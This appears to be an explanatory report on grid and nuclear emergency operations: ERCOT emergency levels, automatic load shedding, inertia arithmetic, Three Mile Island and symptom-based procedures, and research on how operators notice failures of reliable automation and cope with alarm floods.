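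| Level | Reserves | Frequency | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 2,500 MW | None | Imports and any remaining generation |
| 2 | Below 2,000 MW | Below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes | Paid cuts by large customers, lower distribution voltage, public appeals |
| 3 | Below 1,500 MW | Below 59.91 Hz for 20 to 25 minutes, or a steady frequency below 59.8 Hz | Disconnecting customers |

At level 1, ERCOT can import up to 1,220 MW and add up to 2,184 MW from plants that can switch from neighbouring grids. At level 2, it can get up to 1,000 MW from large industrial customers who are paid to stand by, and another 1,200 to 1,300 MW by lowering the voltage on local networks. These are planning estimates, and a storm that causes a shortage in Texas may also leave its neighbours with little power to spare. ERCOT raised the reserve minimums because of the growing share of wind, solar and batteries,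 according to Voice of Denton's *ERCOT Updates Emergency Reserve Requirements*.

The operator who watches frequency has a more detailed timetable. After 10 minutes below 59.91 hertz, the operator calls companies whose plants are producing less than their targets, raises the targets by hand and runs the dispatch software again. At 15 minutes, the operator can cut exports and call on large customers. ERCOT may go to level 3 at 20 minutes, and at 25 minutes it must do so and start shedding load. The limit is 30 minutes, so utilities have five minutes to carry out an order given at minute 25.

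This timetable suits a small, lasting shortage. Under ERCOT's control settings, a tenth of a hertz corresponds to an imbalance of 895 MW, so a grid stuck at 59.91 hertz is short by about 800 MW. ERCOT lets its operators skip the timetable if frequency falls further. They may go straight to level 3 if it settles below 59.8 hertz, and they must if it settles below 59.5. The triggers are all symptoms, so operators can act on them without knowing the cause.

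As the emergency eases, ERCOT restores disconnected customers before it releases the large customers who were paid to cut their use. It then ends the other measures level by level.

ERCOT has ordered controlled outages only four times since it was established. It shed 500 MW in 1989, 1,000 MW in 2006, 4,000 MW in 2011 and 20,000 MW in February 2021. Many of its operators have probably never given the order outside a simulator.

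### Automatic defence plans

When frequency falls quickly, automatic schemes act first. A relay at a substation measures the local frequency and opens a breaker if it drops below a set value. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* describes the purpose as stopping the fall, helping frequency recover and preserving the system as a last resort.

In Texas, fast reserves such as batteries respond when grid frequency falls to 59.85 hertz, certain hydro plants at 59.80, and large customers with relays at 59.70. Below that, relays start disconnecting ordinary customers. In 2024, ERCOT changed these disconnections from three stages to five, each covering 5% of load, and added a stage at 59.1 hertz, according to its *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024).

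In Europe, the European Commission sets these values for automatic disconnection:

| Grid | First step | Load disconnected by then | Final required step | Total disconnected by then | Minimum number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 49.0 Hz | 5% | 48.0 Hz | 45% | 6 |
| Nordic countries | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 5% | 48.0 Hz | 30% | 2 |
| Great Britain | 48.8 Hz | 5% | 48.0 Hz | 50% | 4 |
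| Ireland | 48.85 Hz | 6% | 48.5 Hz | 60% | 6 |

The target rises in a straight line between the first and final steps. At 48.5 hertz, for example, continental Europe should have disconnected 25% of its load, give or take 7 percentage points. Storage plants that are charging must switch to generating or disconnect before any customers lose power.

European grid companies also must not add any deliberate delay to the relays, whereas ERCOT requires a delay of at least a tenth of a second. The Texas delay presumably keeps relays from tripping on a brief measurement error, but a delay also lets frequency fall further, so both choices make sense.

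A relay that responds only to frequency will disconnect its circuit even when rooftop solar panels are feeding more power into it than customers are using, which makes the shortage worse. The European rules require companies to allow for such generation when they choose where to put relays. A person could in principle notice the problem on the day and pick a different circuit, but only if there is time.

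Low-frequency relays also don't protect against high voltage, which was part of the 2025 Iberian blackout. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Europe's procedure for manual disconnection is meant for overloads, low voltage and power shortages.

### How long a person has

Right after a generator fails, the grid makes up the missing power from the energy in its spinning machines, which slow down. The inertia constant measures this energy as the number of seconds for which it could supply the system's full capacity. The initial rate at which frequency falls is:

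rate of fall = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)

Suppose a 50-hertz system with 30 GW of capacity and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 3 GW of generation. Its frequency falls at 3 × 50 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.6 hertz per second. The spinning machines hold 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy, so a 3 GW shortage drains 2.5% of it in the first second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because a machine's energy depends on the square of its speed, so the speed falls by only half that percentage, 1.25%. Frequency falls by the same 1.25%, which is 0.625 hertz.

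At that rate, frequency would reach 49 hertz, where relays in continental Europe start disconnecting customers, in 1.6 seconds, and 48 hertz 1.6 seconds after that. No operator can read an alarm, make a decision and phone a utility in that time, but the relays can disconnect customers that quickly. If demand is close to 30 GW, the first 5% they disconnect is about 1.5 GW, half of the missing power, so the fall slows to about 0.3 hertz per second.

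The formula leaves out several things, including responses that counter a fall in frequency. Governors start to raise the output of other plants within seconds, batteries can respond faster, and many motors draw less power as frequency drops. On a healthy grid, these responses usually stop the fall before any customers lose power.

The calculation also omits the inertia lost with the failed generators. If they had the same inertia constant as the rest, 27 GW of spinning capacity would remain, and frequency would initially fall at about 0.7 hertz per second. The disturbance may then cause more generators to disconnect, which would worsen the shortage. Frequency also differs briefly from place to place, so some relays will detect a faster fall than others. The formula describes only a shortage of power, so it can't be used to estimate how long operators have when voltage is rising or a line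 is overheating.

Inertia alone almost never gives a person enough time to respond. On the same system, frequency would take five minutes or more to fall by 1 hertz only if the loss were no more than 16 MW. Governors and reserves give operators minutes to act by holding frequency fairly steady while the shortage continues. Operators need to use that time to replace the reserves before something else fails.

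Even then, time can be short, because most of it is used up before any equipment moves. As an illustration, operators might have 15 minutes to fix an overload. If five pass before contingency analysis reveals it, and they spend two minutes checking the readings, three agreeing on what to do and two on the phone, the utility has three minutes left to open the breakers.

### Acting on doubtful evidence

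Operators may have to decide before they know whether the danger is real. A simple rule is to compare the cost of acting with the expected loss from doing nothing. If the action would certainly prevent a collapse, it is worth taking when:

probability of collapse > cost of acting ÷ loss prevented

Suppose an operator could shed 500 MW for an hour, which would leave customers without 500 MWh. A collapse would cut off 25 GW for ten hours, or 250,000 MWh. The threshold is 500 ÷ 250,000, or 0.2%. By this rule, the operator should shed the load whenever the chance of collapse is above one in 500, even if the alarm is very probably false.

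The threshold is higher if shedding might not work. If it would prevent only half of such collapses, the probability must exceed 0.4%, and if it would prevent one in ten, 2%. The threshold also rises with the amount of energy shed. Shedding 5 GW for five hours would cut off 25,000 MWh and raise the threshold to 10%. Real load sheds vary widely in size. In August 2025, equipment failures at a substation in Baltimore led to a load shed of 20 MW for about half an hour, according to RTO Insider's *energy emergency alert (EEA)*. That is about 10 MWh, or one fiftieth of the amount in the first example.

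Shedding can also cause harm, for instance by pushing up a voltage that is already too high. The operator should then subtract the chance that shedding causes a collapse from the chance that it prevents one. When the threshold for shedding is this low, even a small chance of causing a collapse can change the decision. If shedding would always stop the original danger but had a 0.3% chance of causing a collapse itself, the chance of collapse without shedding would have to be above 0.5% to justify it.

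The rule also assumes that the operator must act now or never. Suppose there is a 1% chance of collapse, spread evenly over the next hour, and a five-minute phone call would settle whether the danger is real. The chance of a collapse during the call is about 0.08%, so the expected loss from waiting is about 210 MWh. But 99 times out of 100, the call would show that the operator doesn't need to shed 500 MWh. Waiting is better here, even though the risk is five times the threshold. Waiting would be a mistake if the whole 1% fell within the next five minutes.

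ERCOT's rule for doubtful software results is more cautious about acting. When contingency analysis predicts that a failure would bring a line close to its emergency rating, operators first check whether the simulated failure is realistic and whether the software's flows roughly match the SCADA readings. If the result is inaccurate, ERCOT tells them not to change generation to relieve the line, and to call an engineer instead. This is sensible for an overload that would happen only after another failure, since unnecessary changes to generation cost money and may overload something else, but it would be a poor rule when the grid might collapse within a few minutes.

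### Why operators may still hesitate

Grid operators describe load shedding as a hard decision, "not an action that any organization or system operator takes lightly" (Pursley, Brown and Stephens, *When manual load shedding is necessary*). That description doesn't show how long operators delay, but there are good reasons to expect some delay.

One is that the rule would have operators cause many unnecessary outages. An operator who acted every time the risk was exactly 0.2% would cut off customers unnecessarily 499 times for every collapse prevented. This would be right on average, but utilities and the public probably wouldn't tolerate it. People would also see each unnecessary outage and know who ordered it, but they wouldn't see the blackouts that were prevented.

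Operators also have no reliable way to tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.02% risk. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that control room staff typically judge risk without any tools designed for it. Real cases are so few that operators can't learn much about such small probabilities from experience either. Megawatt-hours are also a crude measure of harm. An hour without power is a nuisance for most households but may be dangerous for someone who depends on medical equipment at home. A long blackout would be much worse for that person, so shedding may still be justified, but the order is harder to give.

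An operator with legal authority to act loses no time asking a manager for permission, and a rule that penalises inaction discourages waiting. Fixed triggers probably help more, because once the frequency has been below 59.91 hertz for 25 minutes, ERCOT's operator no longer has to estimate a probability. The decision is still hard when no trigger applies and the readings look normal or contradict each other.

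### What makes an override independent

If an override depends on the system it is meant to replace, one fault can disable both. Planners therefore have to check the override's sensors, communications, power supply and staff separately.

Frequency is the easiest measurement to check, because the whole grid shares it. If the energy management system (EMS) or AGC is down, ERCOT's operators can read frequency from displays on the control room wall or from separate feeds at two sites. If AGC is using a faulty frequency meter, they can exclude that meter. The flow on a particular line is harder to check. ERCOT compares SCADA readings with the state estimator's results, which can reveal many errors, but the estimator uses those same readings. If only one meter covers the line, the estimate matches its reading, even if that reading is wrong. A better check is to call someone who can read a different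 instrument.

NERC requires transmission operators to have redundant data communications equipment with separate routes inside their main control centre. They must test the backup at least every 90 days and start to fix it within two hours if the test fails. The redundancy protects against a broken cable or a failed router, but if a sensor is wrong, both routes will deliver the same wrong value. A backup control centre is useful if operators have to leave the building, but if it runs the same software on the same network model, it will probably repeat the main centre's mistakes.

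ERCOT gives its load shedding orders by phone, so they don't depend on its energy management system (EMS). But the utility that takes the call normally opens the breakers through its own SCADA system. If SCADA has failed too, the utility has to send crews, which could take hours. Automatic load shedding relays need neither a phone nor a data link, so the automatic defence plan depends less on the control room's software than the manual override does.

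An override also needs power, possibly during a blackout. A substation breaker usually needs a battery to open it, so a dead battery can leave it stuck closed. A pressurised water reactor avoids this problem because its control rods fall when the power goes off. Phones need backup power too, and the European rules require voice links to have enough for at least 24 hours.

Nuclear regulators have gone further than grid regulators in requiring different equipment as well as duplicate equipment. Since 1984, US rules have required pressurised water reactors to have a separate system that starts emergency feedwater and trips the turbine if the reactor fails to shut down. This system must differ from the normal trip system from the sensors' output to the final device. The two systems may share sensors, however, so a false reading could still cause both to respond wrongly.

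An emergency override needs tested equipment and practised operators. The European Commission requires grid companies to test their load-disconnection relays periodically. Cassiadoro and colleagues list the ability to take manual control among the things operators expect from any new control room tool. An AI component would need a bypass that doesn't run through it. However, a manual mode is of little use if nobody on shift has used it recently. Simulator training can cover the phone calls and the switching, but if the simulator's displays are always correct, operators never practise deciding that a display is wrong.

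## Can a procedure work on a fault that nobody has diagnosed?

Operators may be able to respond safely without knowing which display is wrong or why. A grid or a power plant can fail in many ways, but most of the dangerous failures eventually disturb the same few quantities. In a reactor, they leave the fuel without enough cooling, and on a grid they push frequency, voltage or line loading past a limit. If operators have an action ready that restores the quantity regardless of what disturbed it, the override can work on a fault that no engineer foresaw and no detector recognised.

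If a plant has 100 components that can each fail in one way, there are 100 single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 combinations of three. Nobody can write a procedure for each of those, let alone practise them all, but it is feasible to write one for each of half a dozen quantities. The nuclear industry adopted this approach after an accident in which operators misread a fault and overrode the automatic system that was dealing with it.

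### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island Unit 2 reactor in Pennsylvania, the main pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once pressure fell, but it stuck open. Control room instruments showed it as closed, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The indicator light depended on the electrical signal sent to the valve, regardless of the valve's actual position.

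Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. No instrument showed whether water covered the core, because in normal operation the reactor vessel was always full. Operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure. But the stuck valve was at the top of that tank. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level stayed high while the core lost water.

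Emergency pumps were adding water to the system. Operators saw the pressuriser filling up, which they wanted to avoid, and cut back the flow. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate because the pressure was so low. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory in nuclear power research* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2022) reports that the core overheated and about 40% of the fuel melted. The NRC found no detectable health effects from the small releases of radioactivity.

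When the accident began, closed valves had also cut off both trains of the backup water supply to the steam generators, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later. Together with the stuck valve, this meant operators had to make sense of several failures at once, with alarms ringing.

Cutting back the flow would have been reasonable if the cooling system had been too full. But it was leaking, so the operators were wrong to override the automatic system. The accident would probably have been much less serious if they had left the emergency pumps alone.

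### From events to safety functions

At the time, emergency procedures were event-based. Operators first identified the accident, such as a broken steam pipe, and then followed the instructions for it. If they misdiagnosed it, they would follow the wrong instructions, and a combination of failures might have no instructions. After the accident, the industry developed symptom-based procedures, which start from measured conditions, so operators can follow them before they know the cause. Hall and colleagues also describe a shift in training towards protecting the plant's cooling first, whatever alarms go off.

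The new procedures still included diagnosis. American Electric Power's *Summary of Westinghouse Owners Group Program to Address NUREG-0737, Item I.C.1* (1981), written on behalf of utilities with Westinghouse reactors, describes two sets of guidelines. If operators can identify the event, they follow the recovery guideline for it while monitoring a few critical safety functions. If they can't, they protect those functions first and keep trying to work out what happened. The utilities planned 14 guidelines for restoring the functions, but expected the event-based guidelines to be enough in the great majority of cases.

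The list of functions is short. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985), which covers a plant in Alabama, has six, in order of priority:

| Priority | Safety function | What operators have to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | No continuing chain reaction |
| 2 | Core cooling | Enough coolant to remove heat from the fuel |
| 3 | Heat sink | Enough water in the steam generators to carry that heat away |
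| 4 | Integrity | A reactor vessel and pipes that hold pressure |
| 5 | Containment | A sealed building around the reactor |
| 6 | Inventory | The normal amount of reactor coolant |

The order follows the three barriers between the radioactive material and the public, which are the fuel and its metal cladding, the cooling system, and the containment building. Functions that protect the fuel mostly come first.

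Operators check each function with a "status tree", a few yes-or-no questions about plant readings that lead to a colour. Green means the function is satisfied. Yellow means it isn't, but operators can choose whether to act. For orange, they act promptly after checking the remaining functions for anything worse. For red, they stop any other recovery and restore that function immediately. They deal with a red for containment before an orange for core cooling, but if both functions are red, they restore core cooling first.

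At Farley, the tree for core cooling checks whether water leaving the core is more than 23°F (13°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. If it isn't, operators should keep the emergency water flowing. The check uses temperature and pressure, so a high level in the pressuriser can't mislead operators as it did at Three Mile Island. The function turns orange if at least five of the temperature sensors above the core read over 700°F (about 370°C), and red if at least five read over 1,200°F (about 650°C).

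### One procedure from start to finish

Rochester Gas and Electric's *Response to Inadequate Core Cooling* (1998) gives the instructions for a red on core cooling at the Ginna plant in New York State. Operators don't need to know why the core is hot. In outline, they do the following:

1. Make sure the emergency pumps have water and are running, start them by hand if necessary, and check that water is flowing into the reactor.
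2. Check whether that is working. If the core has cooled below 1,200°F and the water level in the vessel is above 52%, they go back to the procedure they were using before. If the level is lower but rising, they repeat the steps from the beginning.
3. If it isn't working, make sure the steam generators have water and the relief valves are closed. If a relief valve won't close, they shut a second valve, the block valve, in the same line.
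4. Release steam from the steam generators as fast as possible. This cools the reactor's water and lowers its pressure, so that pressurised tanks and low-pressure pumps can push more water in.
5. Leave the procedure once the core is below 1,200°F, the pipes carrying hot water from the reactor are below 320°F (160°C) and the water level is above 77%. Operators then move to a procedure for a loss of coolant, which covers the longer recovery.
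6. If the core is still above 1,200°F, start a main coolant pump to force water and steam through it, even if the pump's normal operating conditions aren't met. If no suitable pump is available, open the relief valves.
7. If the temperature keeps rising, switch to the guidelines for severe accidents.

Operators close the relief valves in step 3 but may open them in step 6 for the same symptom, because by then the gentler measures have failed. Checking whether each action worked replaces some of the diagnosis.

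*Response to Inadequate Core Cooling*, the version of the procedure from New Jersey's Salem Generating Station, gives reasons for each step. It explains that operators close the relief valves in case one has stuck open undetected, as happened at Three Mile Island. But at Ginna, operators shut the block valve only if the relief valve won't close. With an indicator like the one at Three Mile Island, they would see "closed" and move on while the leak continued. The other steps would still get water into the core, so the procedure doesn't depend entirely on that indicator. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required plants to install more direct indications of these valves' positions.

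### The same idea on a grid

Grid operators also act on symptoms. If frequency stays low for 25 minutes, ERCOT's operators shed load whether the cause is a failed generator, a bad forecast or a fault in automatic generation control. They can then see whether frequency recovers and shed more if it doesn't. Voltage and loading limits work similarly, but the right action depends more on where the problem is.

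| Symptom | Typical response | How the response can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | Raise generation, disconnect customers | The disconnected circuit was exporting solar power |
| High frequency | Cut generation | The plants that shut down were helping to control voltage |
| Low voltage | Switch in capacitors, shed load nearby | Voltage climbs too high when demand falls |
| High voltage | Switch in reactors, open lightly loaded lines | Fewer lines remain to carry power if another fails |
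| Overloaded line | Change generation, shed load at the receiving end | Shedding load at the sending end increases the flow |

Frequency is the easiest case, because low frequency always means the grid needs more generation or less demand. An overloaded line is harder. Suppose a region generates 1,000 MW, uses 600 MW and exports the other 400 MW over a line rated for 350 MW. If operators disconnect 100 MW of customers inside the region and its plants keep running as before, the flow rises to 500 MW. If they cut the region's generation by 100 MW instead, the flow falls to 300 MW.

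A more basic difference is that a grid has no single safe state, whereas a shut-down reactor gets safer with time as long as cooling continues. The reactor's decay heat falls to around 1% of full power within a few hours and about 0.5% after a day. Its owner can leave it shut down for months and lose only the electricity. Reactor operators therefore know what condition they are trying to reach.

Switching off a whole grid would protect much of the equipment, but it would cause the blackout operators are trying to prevent. Nuclear plants would have to rely on backup power for cooling, and many other plants need outside power to restart. A grid that has shed some of its load still has to balance supply and demand, and another failure can start the emergency again. Splitting the grid doesn't avoid this, since each part then has to balance on its own with fewer generators.

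### When symptoms are false, ambiguous or late

A procedure can work on an undiagnosed fault only if the instruments measure the symptom correctly, the same action suits every likely cause, and the symptom appears early enough. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level reading was accurate, but it misled operators because they took it as evidence of how much water was in the whole reactor coolant system.

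Using several instruments helps with false readings. Farley's requirement for five hot sensors allows for some of them failing high. Suppose a core has 40 such sensors and each has a 1% chance of falsely reading hot. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 33%, but the chance that at least five do is only about 1 in 20,000. If there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared fault that made them all read hot, that fault would account for nearly all of the risk of five or more false readings.

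The heat, steam and radiation from an accident can cause errors in many instruments at once. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* therefore raises the required margin below boiling from 23°F to 189°F at one unit, and to 223°F at the other, when conditions inside the containment building are bad. This precaution is sensible, but such a wide margin will sometimes lead operators to treat adequate cooling as inadequate. Using different kinds of instrument protects better than adding more of the same kind. Ginna's operators, for example, check both temperature and water level before they leave the procedure.

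Ambiguous symptoms are a harder problem. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an early assessment of the new approach, concluded that it could work in theory, but warned that different accidents with similar symptoms could lead to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. Operators can often distinguish such cases by taking another measurement, without finding the cause. For the overloaded line above, they need to know only which way the power is flowing. However, each extra measurement can also be wrong.

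Treating one symptom can also worsen another. Shedding load raises a low frequency but may push up a voltage that is already too high. Before the 2025 Iberian blackout, a standard protocol for damping oscillations also raised voltage. Nuclear operators settle such conflicts by following the fixed order of safety functions, but their remedies can still do damage. For example, cooling the reactor very quickly may crack a vessel that radiation has made brittle. A fixed order would suit a grid less well, because whether frequency or voltage is more urgent depends on the place and on how fast each is changing.

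Even the right response mostly gives operators more time to diagnose the fault. American Electric Power acknowledges that operators can't fully recover a plant until they know the state of its safety functions, barriers and equipment. This seems to match how operators work in practice. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019), two operators who took part in a simulator test with false readings said they follow procedures first and generally diagnose only once the plant is stable. A grid operator can do the same if the grid holds steady, but a hidden fault that is still active, such as a controller driving voltage the wrong way, may undo each correction.

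Timing is the most serious limit for grids. By the time the sensors at Farley read 1,200°F, most of the water has left the cooling system. The lower thresholds give earlier warning but are less conclusive, because in some events the water in the reactor can reach its boiling point while cooling is still adequate. Layered triggers let operators start with mild action and take more drastic action as the evidence gets stronger. Grids also have layers, including relays that act in the seconds when no person could respond.

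Grid operators rely on contingency analysis for an earlier trigger. But the analysis depends on the network model, so it can be wrong when the model is wrong, which is when operators need an override that doesn't depend on the model. If a breaker is open while its signal reads "closed", frequency, voltage and loading may all stay within limits, and contingency analysis may show a secure grid. The first symptom that triggers a procedure may then appear only when another line trips, and by then the grid could be seconds from a cascade.

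## How well do people notice when reliable automation fails?

Before symptoms appear, someone has to notice the problem while the displays look normal and the automation seems to be working. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that people are badly placed to do this. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, mainly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare failures. Operators also usually take over when the process is already behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice than someone who runs the process by hand all day.

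Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies of process plants and aircraft and ran no new experiment. She thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The same problem arises with symptom-based procedures, because an operator still has to notice when none of them fits.

### Why people miss failures

One reason people miss failures is that their vigilance declines. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm system can watch instead, but then someone has to notice if it fails. Operators in Ohio didn't notice that theirs had failed before the 2003 blackout. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

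Vigilance may be a smaller problem on a busy day shift, when grid operators have switching orders to write and calls to answer. But busy people are prone to complacency, which means checking automation less often than they should. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe this as a shift of attention from automated tasks to manual ones. In one experiment they review, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, while reliability made no difference to people with only one task. Complacency persisted when other researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, and it affects experts as well.

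Neglecting reliable automation can be reasonable. Suppose an operator spends one minute in every ten checking a program that fails once in 1,000 twelve-hour shifts. That is 1,200 hours of checking for each failure, which takes time from other work that also keeps the grid safe. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure would do, and it might cause a blackout.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automatic system's output, or on the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. Suppose a line with a limit of 120 MW is carrying 130 MW, but two faulty meters both read 100 MW. The state estimator rejects the one good reading, and no alarm sounds. An operator who does nothing because there was no alarm makes an error of omission. If the line were carrying 100 MW and the faulty meters both read 130 MW, an operator who cut generation to relieve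 the line would make an error of commission.

Sometimes a person can't properly check the output. Contingency analysis tests thousands of possible losses in a few minutes, far more than anyone could work through by hand. Bainbridge argued that people can judge only whether such a system's decisions look acceptable. The rough estimate for three parallel lines is this kind of check, and would catch a large error but not a small one.

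Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a power plant loses 5 MW of output every minute and automatic generation control (AGC) replaces it from 300 MW of reserves. Frequency would look normal for an hour and begin to fall only once the reserves were gone. An operator who watched the reserves would see the problem much earlier. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements, such as this fall in reserves, and that they be designed to fail obviously.

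### Losing track and losing skill

An operator who notices a failure still has to understand the state of the system. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only monitored the automation may have to take over without that knowledge. The most urgent limits on a grid allow about 15 minutes, and an operator starting with no knowledge of the system's state could use all of that time working it out. Grid operators seldom start with no knowledge, since they do most of the switching themselves. They are more likely to lose track of a job that software has handled all shift.

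Manual skill fades gradually. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who only monitors will eventually perform like a beginner again. The operator then can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Unused knowledge also fades. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

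*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis on Nordic control rooms, describes a type of balancing reserve that operators activated mainly by phone. Transmission companies were automating this as trading periods shrank from 60 minutes to 15. Phone calls are the obvious fallback if the new system fails, but in ten years some operators on shift may never have balanced the grid that way.

### What the experiments found

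When automation fails and a person takes over the task by hand, psychologists call it "return to manual". In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them wrote with another colleague. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and correlated that order with the order of the results. A correlation of 1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

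| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these except the workload result are statistically significant. But they measure how consistently results moved in one direction, so −0.34 doesn't mean performance fell by a third. Five of the nine experiments on return to manual found worse performance with more automation. One of the sharpest trade-offs came from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), in which situation awareness also fell as automation increased.

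The trade-off was stronger when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. Among six experiments that compared the two, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though six experiments are too few to put much weight on the exact numbers. A likely explanation is that people who still choose the actions have to keep track of the situation. On a grid, contingency analysis only supplies information, while AGC acts by itself, so operators may find it harder to take over from AGC.

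Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft that would pass too close together. For half the students, the automation resolved these conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, including some that would have passed at a safe distance, and the students decided which pairs needed action.

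Each student worked for 90 minutes and faced 30 conflicts, six of which the automation missed. Students received no message about the misses, but the aircraft stayed visible on the map. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, but they did not leave significantly more of them unresolved. Students with the less automated version made more unnecessary interventions.

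This only partly confirms the pattern. More automation slowed the students down after a failure, but it didn't clearly make them miss more, and the reduction in workload wasn't statistically significant. Griffiths and colleagues also didn't measure situation awareness or how well the students detected conflicts when the automation was working.

Twelve seconds hardly matters to a grid operator who has 15 minutes, though it may in air traffic control. It matters more whether the operator catches the failure at all, and in this experiment that varied with workload and fatigue. When a student's workload rose one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. When fatigue rose by one point, the odds fell by a factor of 1.4. This is worrying for people on 12-hour shifts, whose workload rises steeply in an emergency.

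Trust had a less consistent effect. When students trusted the automation more than usual, they were more likely to resolve conflicts it had missed, but in an earlier experiment by Griffiths and others, responses slowed as trust rose. Control rooms probably shouldn't base policy on either result.

### Do the results apply to professional operators?

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenged the lumberjack effect with an experiment on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews carried out procedures by hand and with three degrees of software support. More automation didn't significantly worsen their performance after a failure, and their situation awareness improved.

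Wickens and colleagues replied that the support software never failed. A valve failed to close, and working software might well help a crew deal with that. They also objected that the test of situation awareness covered which readings were important but not their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. The operators' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

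The point about the valve seems right, and the same distinction matters on a grid. More automation may help an operator handle a tripped line when the software works properly, but that is little evidence of what happens when the state estimator is wrong. However, the reply doesn't make the meta-analysis good evidence about professionals, because 14 of its 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex, realistic simulations is ambiguous.

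Experiments on students could underestimate or overestimate how well grid operators notice failures. Grid operators know their system much better than students know a task they learned that morning. Operators also work in teams and can phone someone who has different instruments. But Griffiths's students met a failure about every 15 minutes, so they had good reason to keep checking. Losses of energy management system (EMS) functions are much rarer, and a grid operator may go years without a serious one. If complacency grows with reliability, laboratory experiments may understate how complacent operators become.

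Experiments that last an afternoon can't measure how much skill someone loses over ten years. People tend to respond worse when highly automated systems fail, and this is plausible for grid operators too, but these studies can't establish how large the effect would be for them. Tests that give licensed operators deliberately false readings come closer to the real problem.

### Too many alarms

Alarms can make up for poor vigilance, but only if operators can keep up with them. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on international standards for process plants, assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes per alarm to assess the situation, act and see the reading recover. It gives these benchmarks for one operator's console:

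| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. The 1% target allows about seven minutes of flood in a twelve-hour shift. According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, which matches the upper end of the centre's range. The magazine also reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry. Even 2,000 a day would be 83 an hour. False alarms alone could reach the limit of 12 an hour, as they would in the earlier example of detectors on 200 transformers.

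Alarm rates in real emergencies can far exceed the benchmarks. The UK's Health and Safety Executive reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. That is about 125 alarms per operator every ten minutes, more than 12 times the threshold for an alarm flood. The safety consultancy exida reports that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed poor alarm management for a 2018 gas well blowout that killed five workers in Oklahoma.

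The benchmarks come from process plants, and the IChemE Safety Centre says other industries should adjust them. A line in a grid's alarm list may need no response, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But if a major grid disturbance produces 500 alarms in ten minutes, reading them at two seconds each takes almost 17 minutes, so an operator can miss the crucial alarm without being inattentive or complacent.

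### Advice from AI during a plant upset

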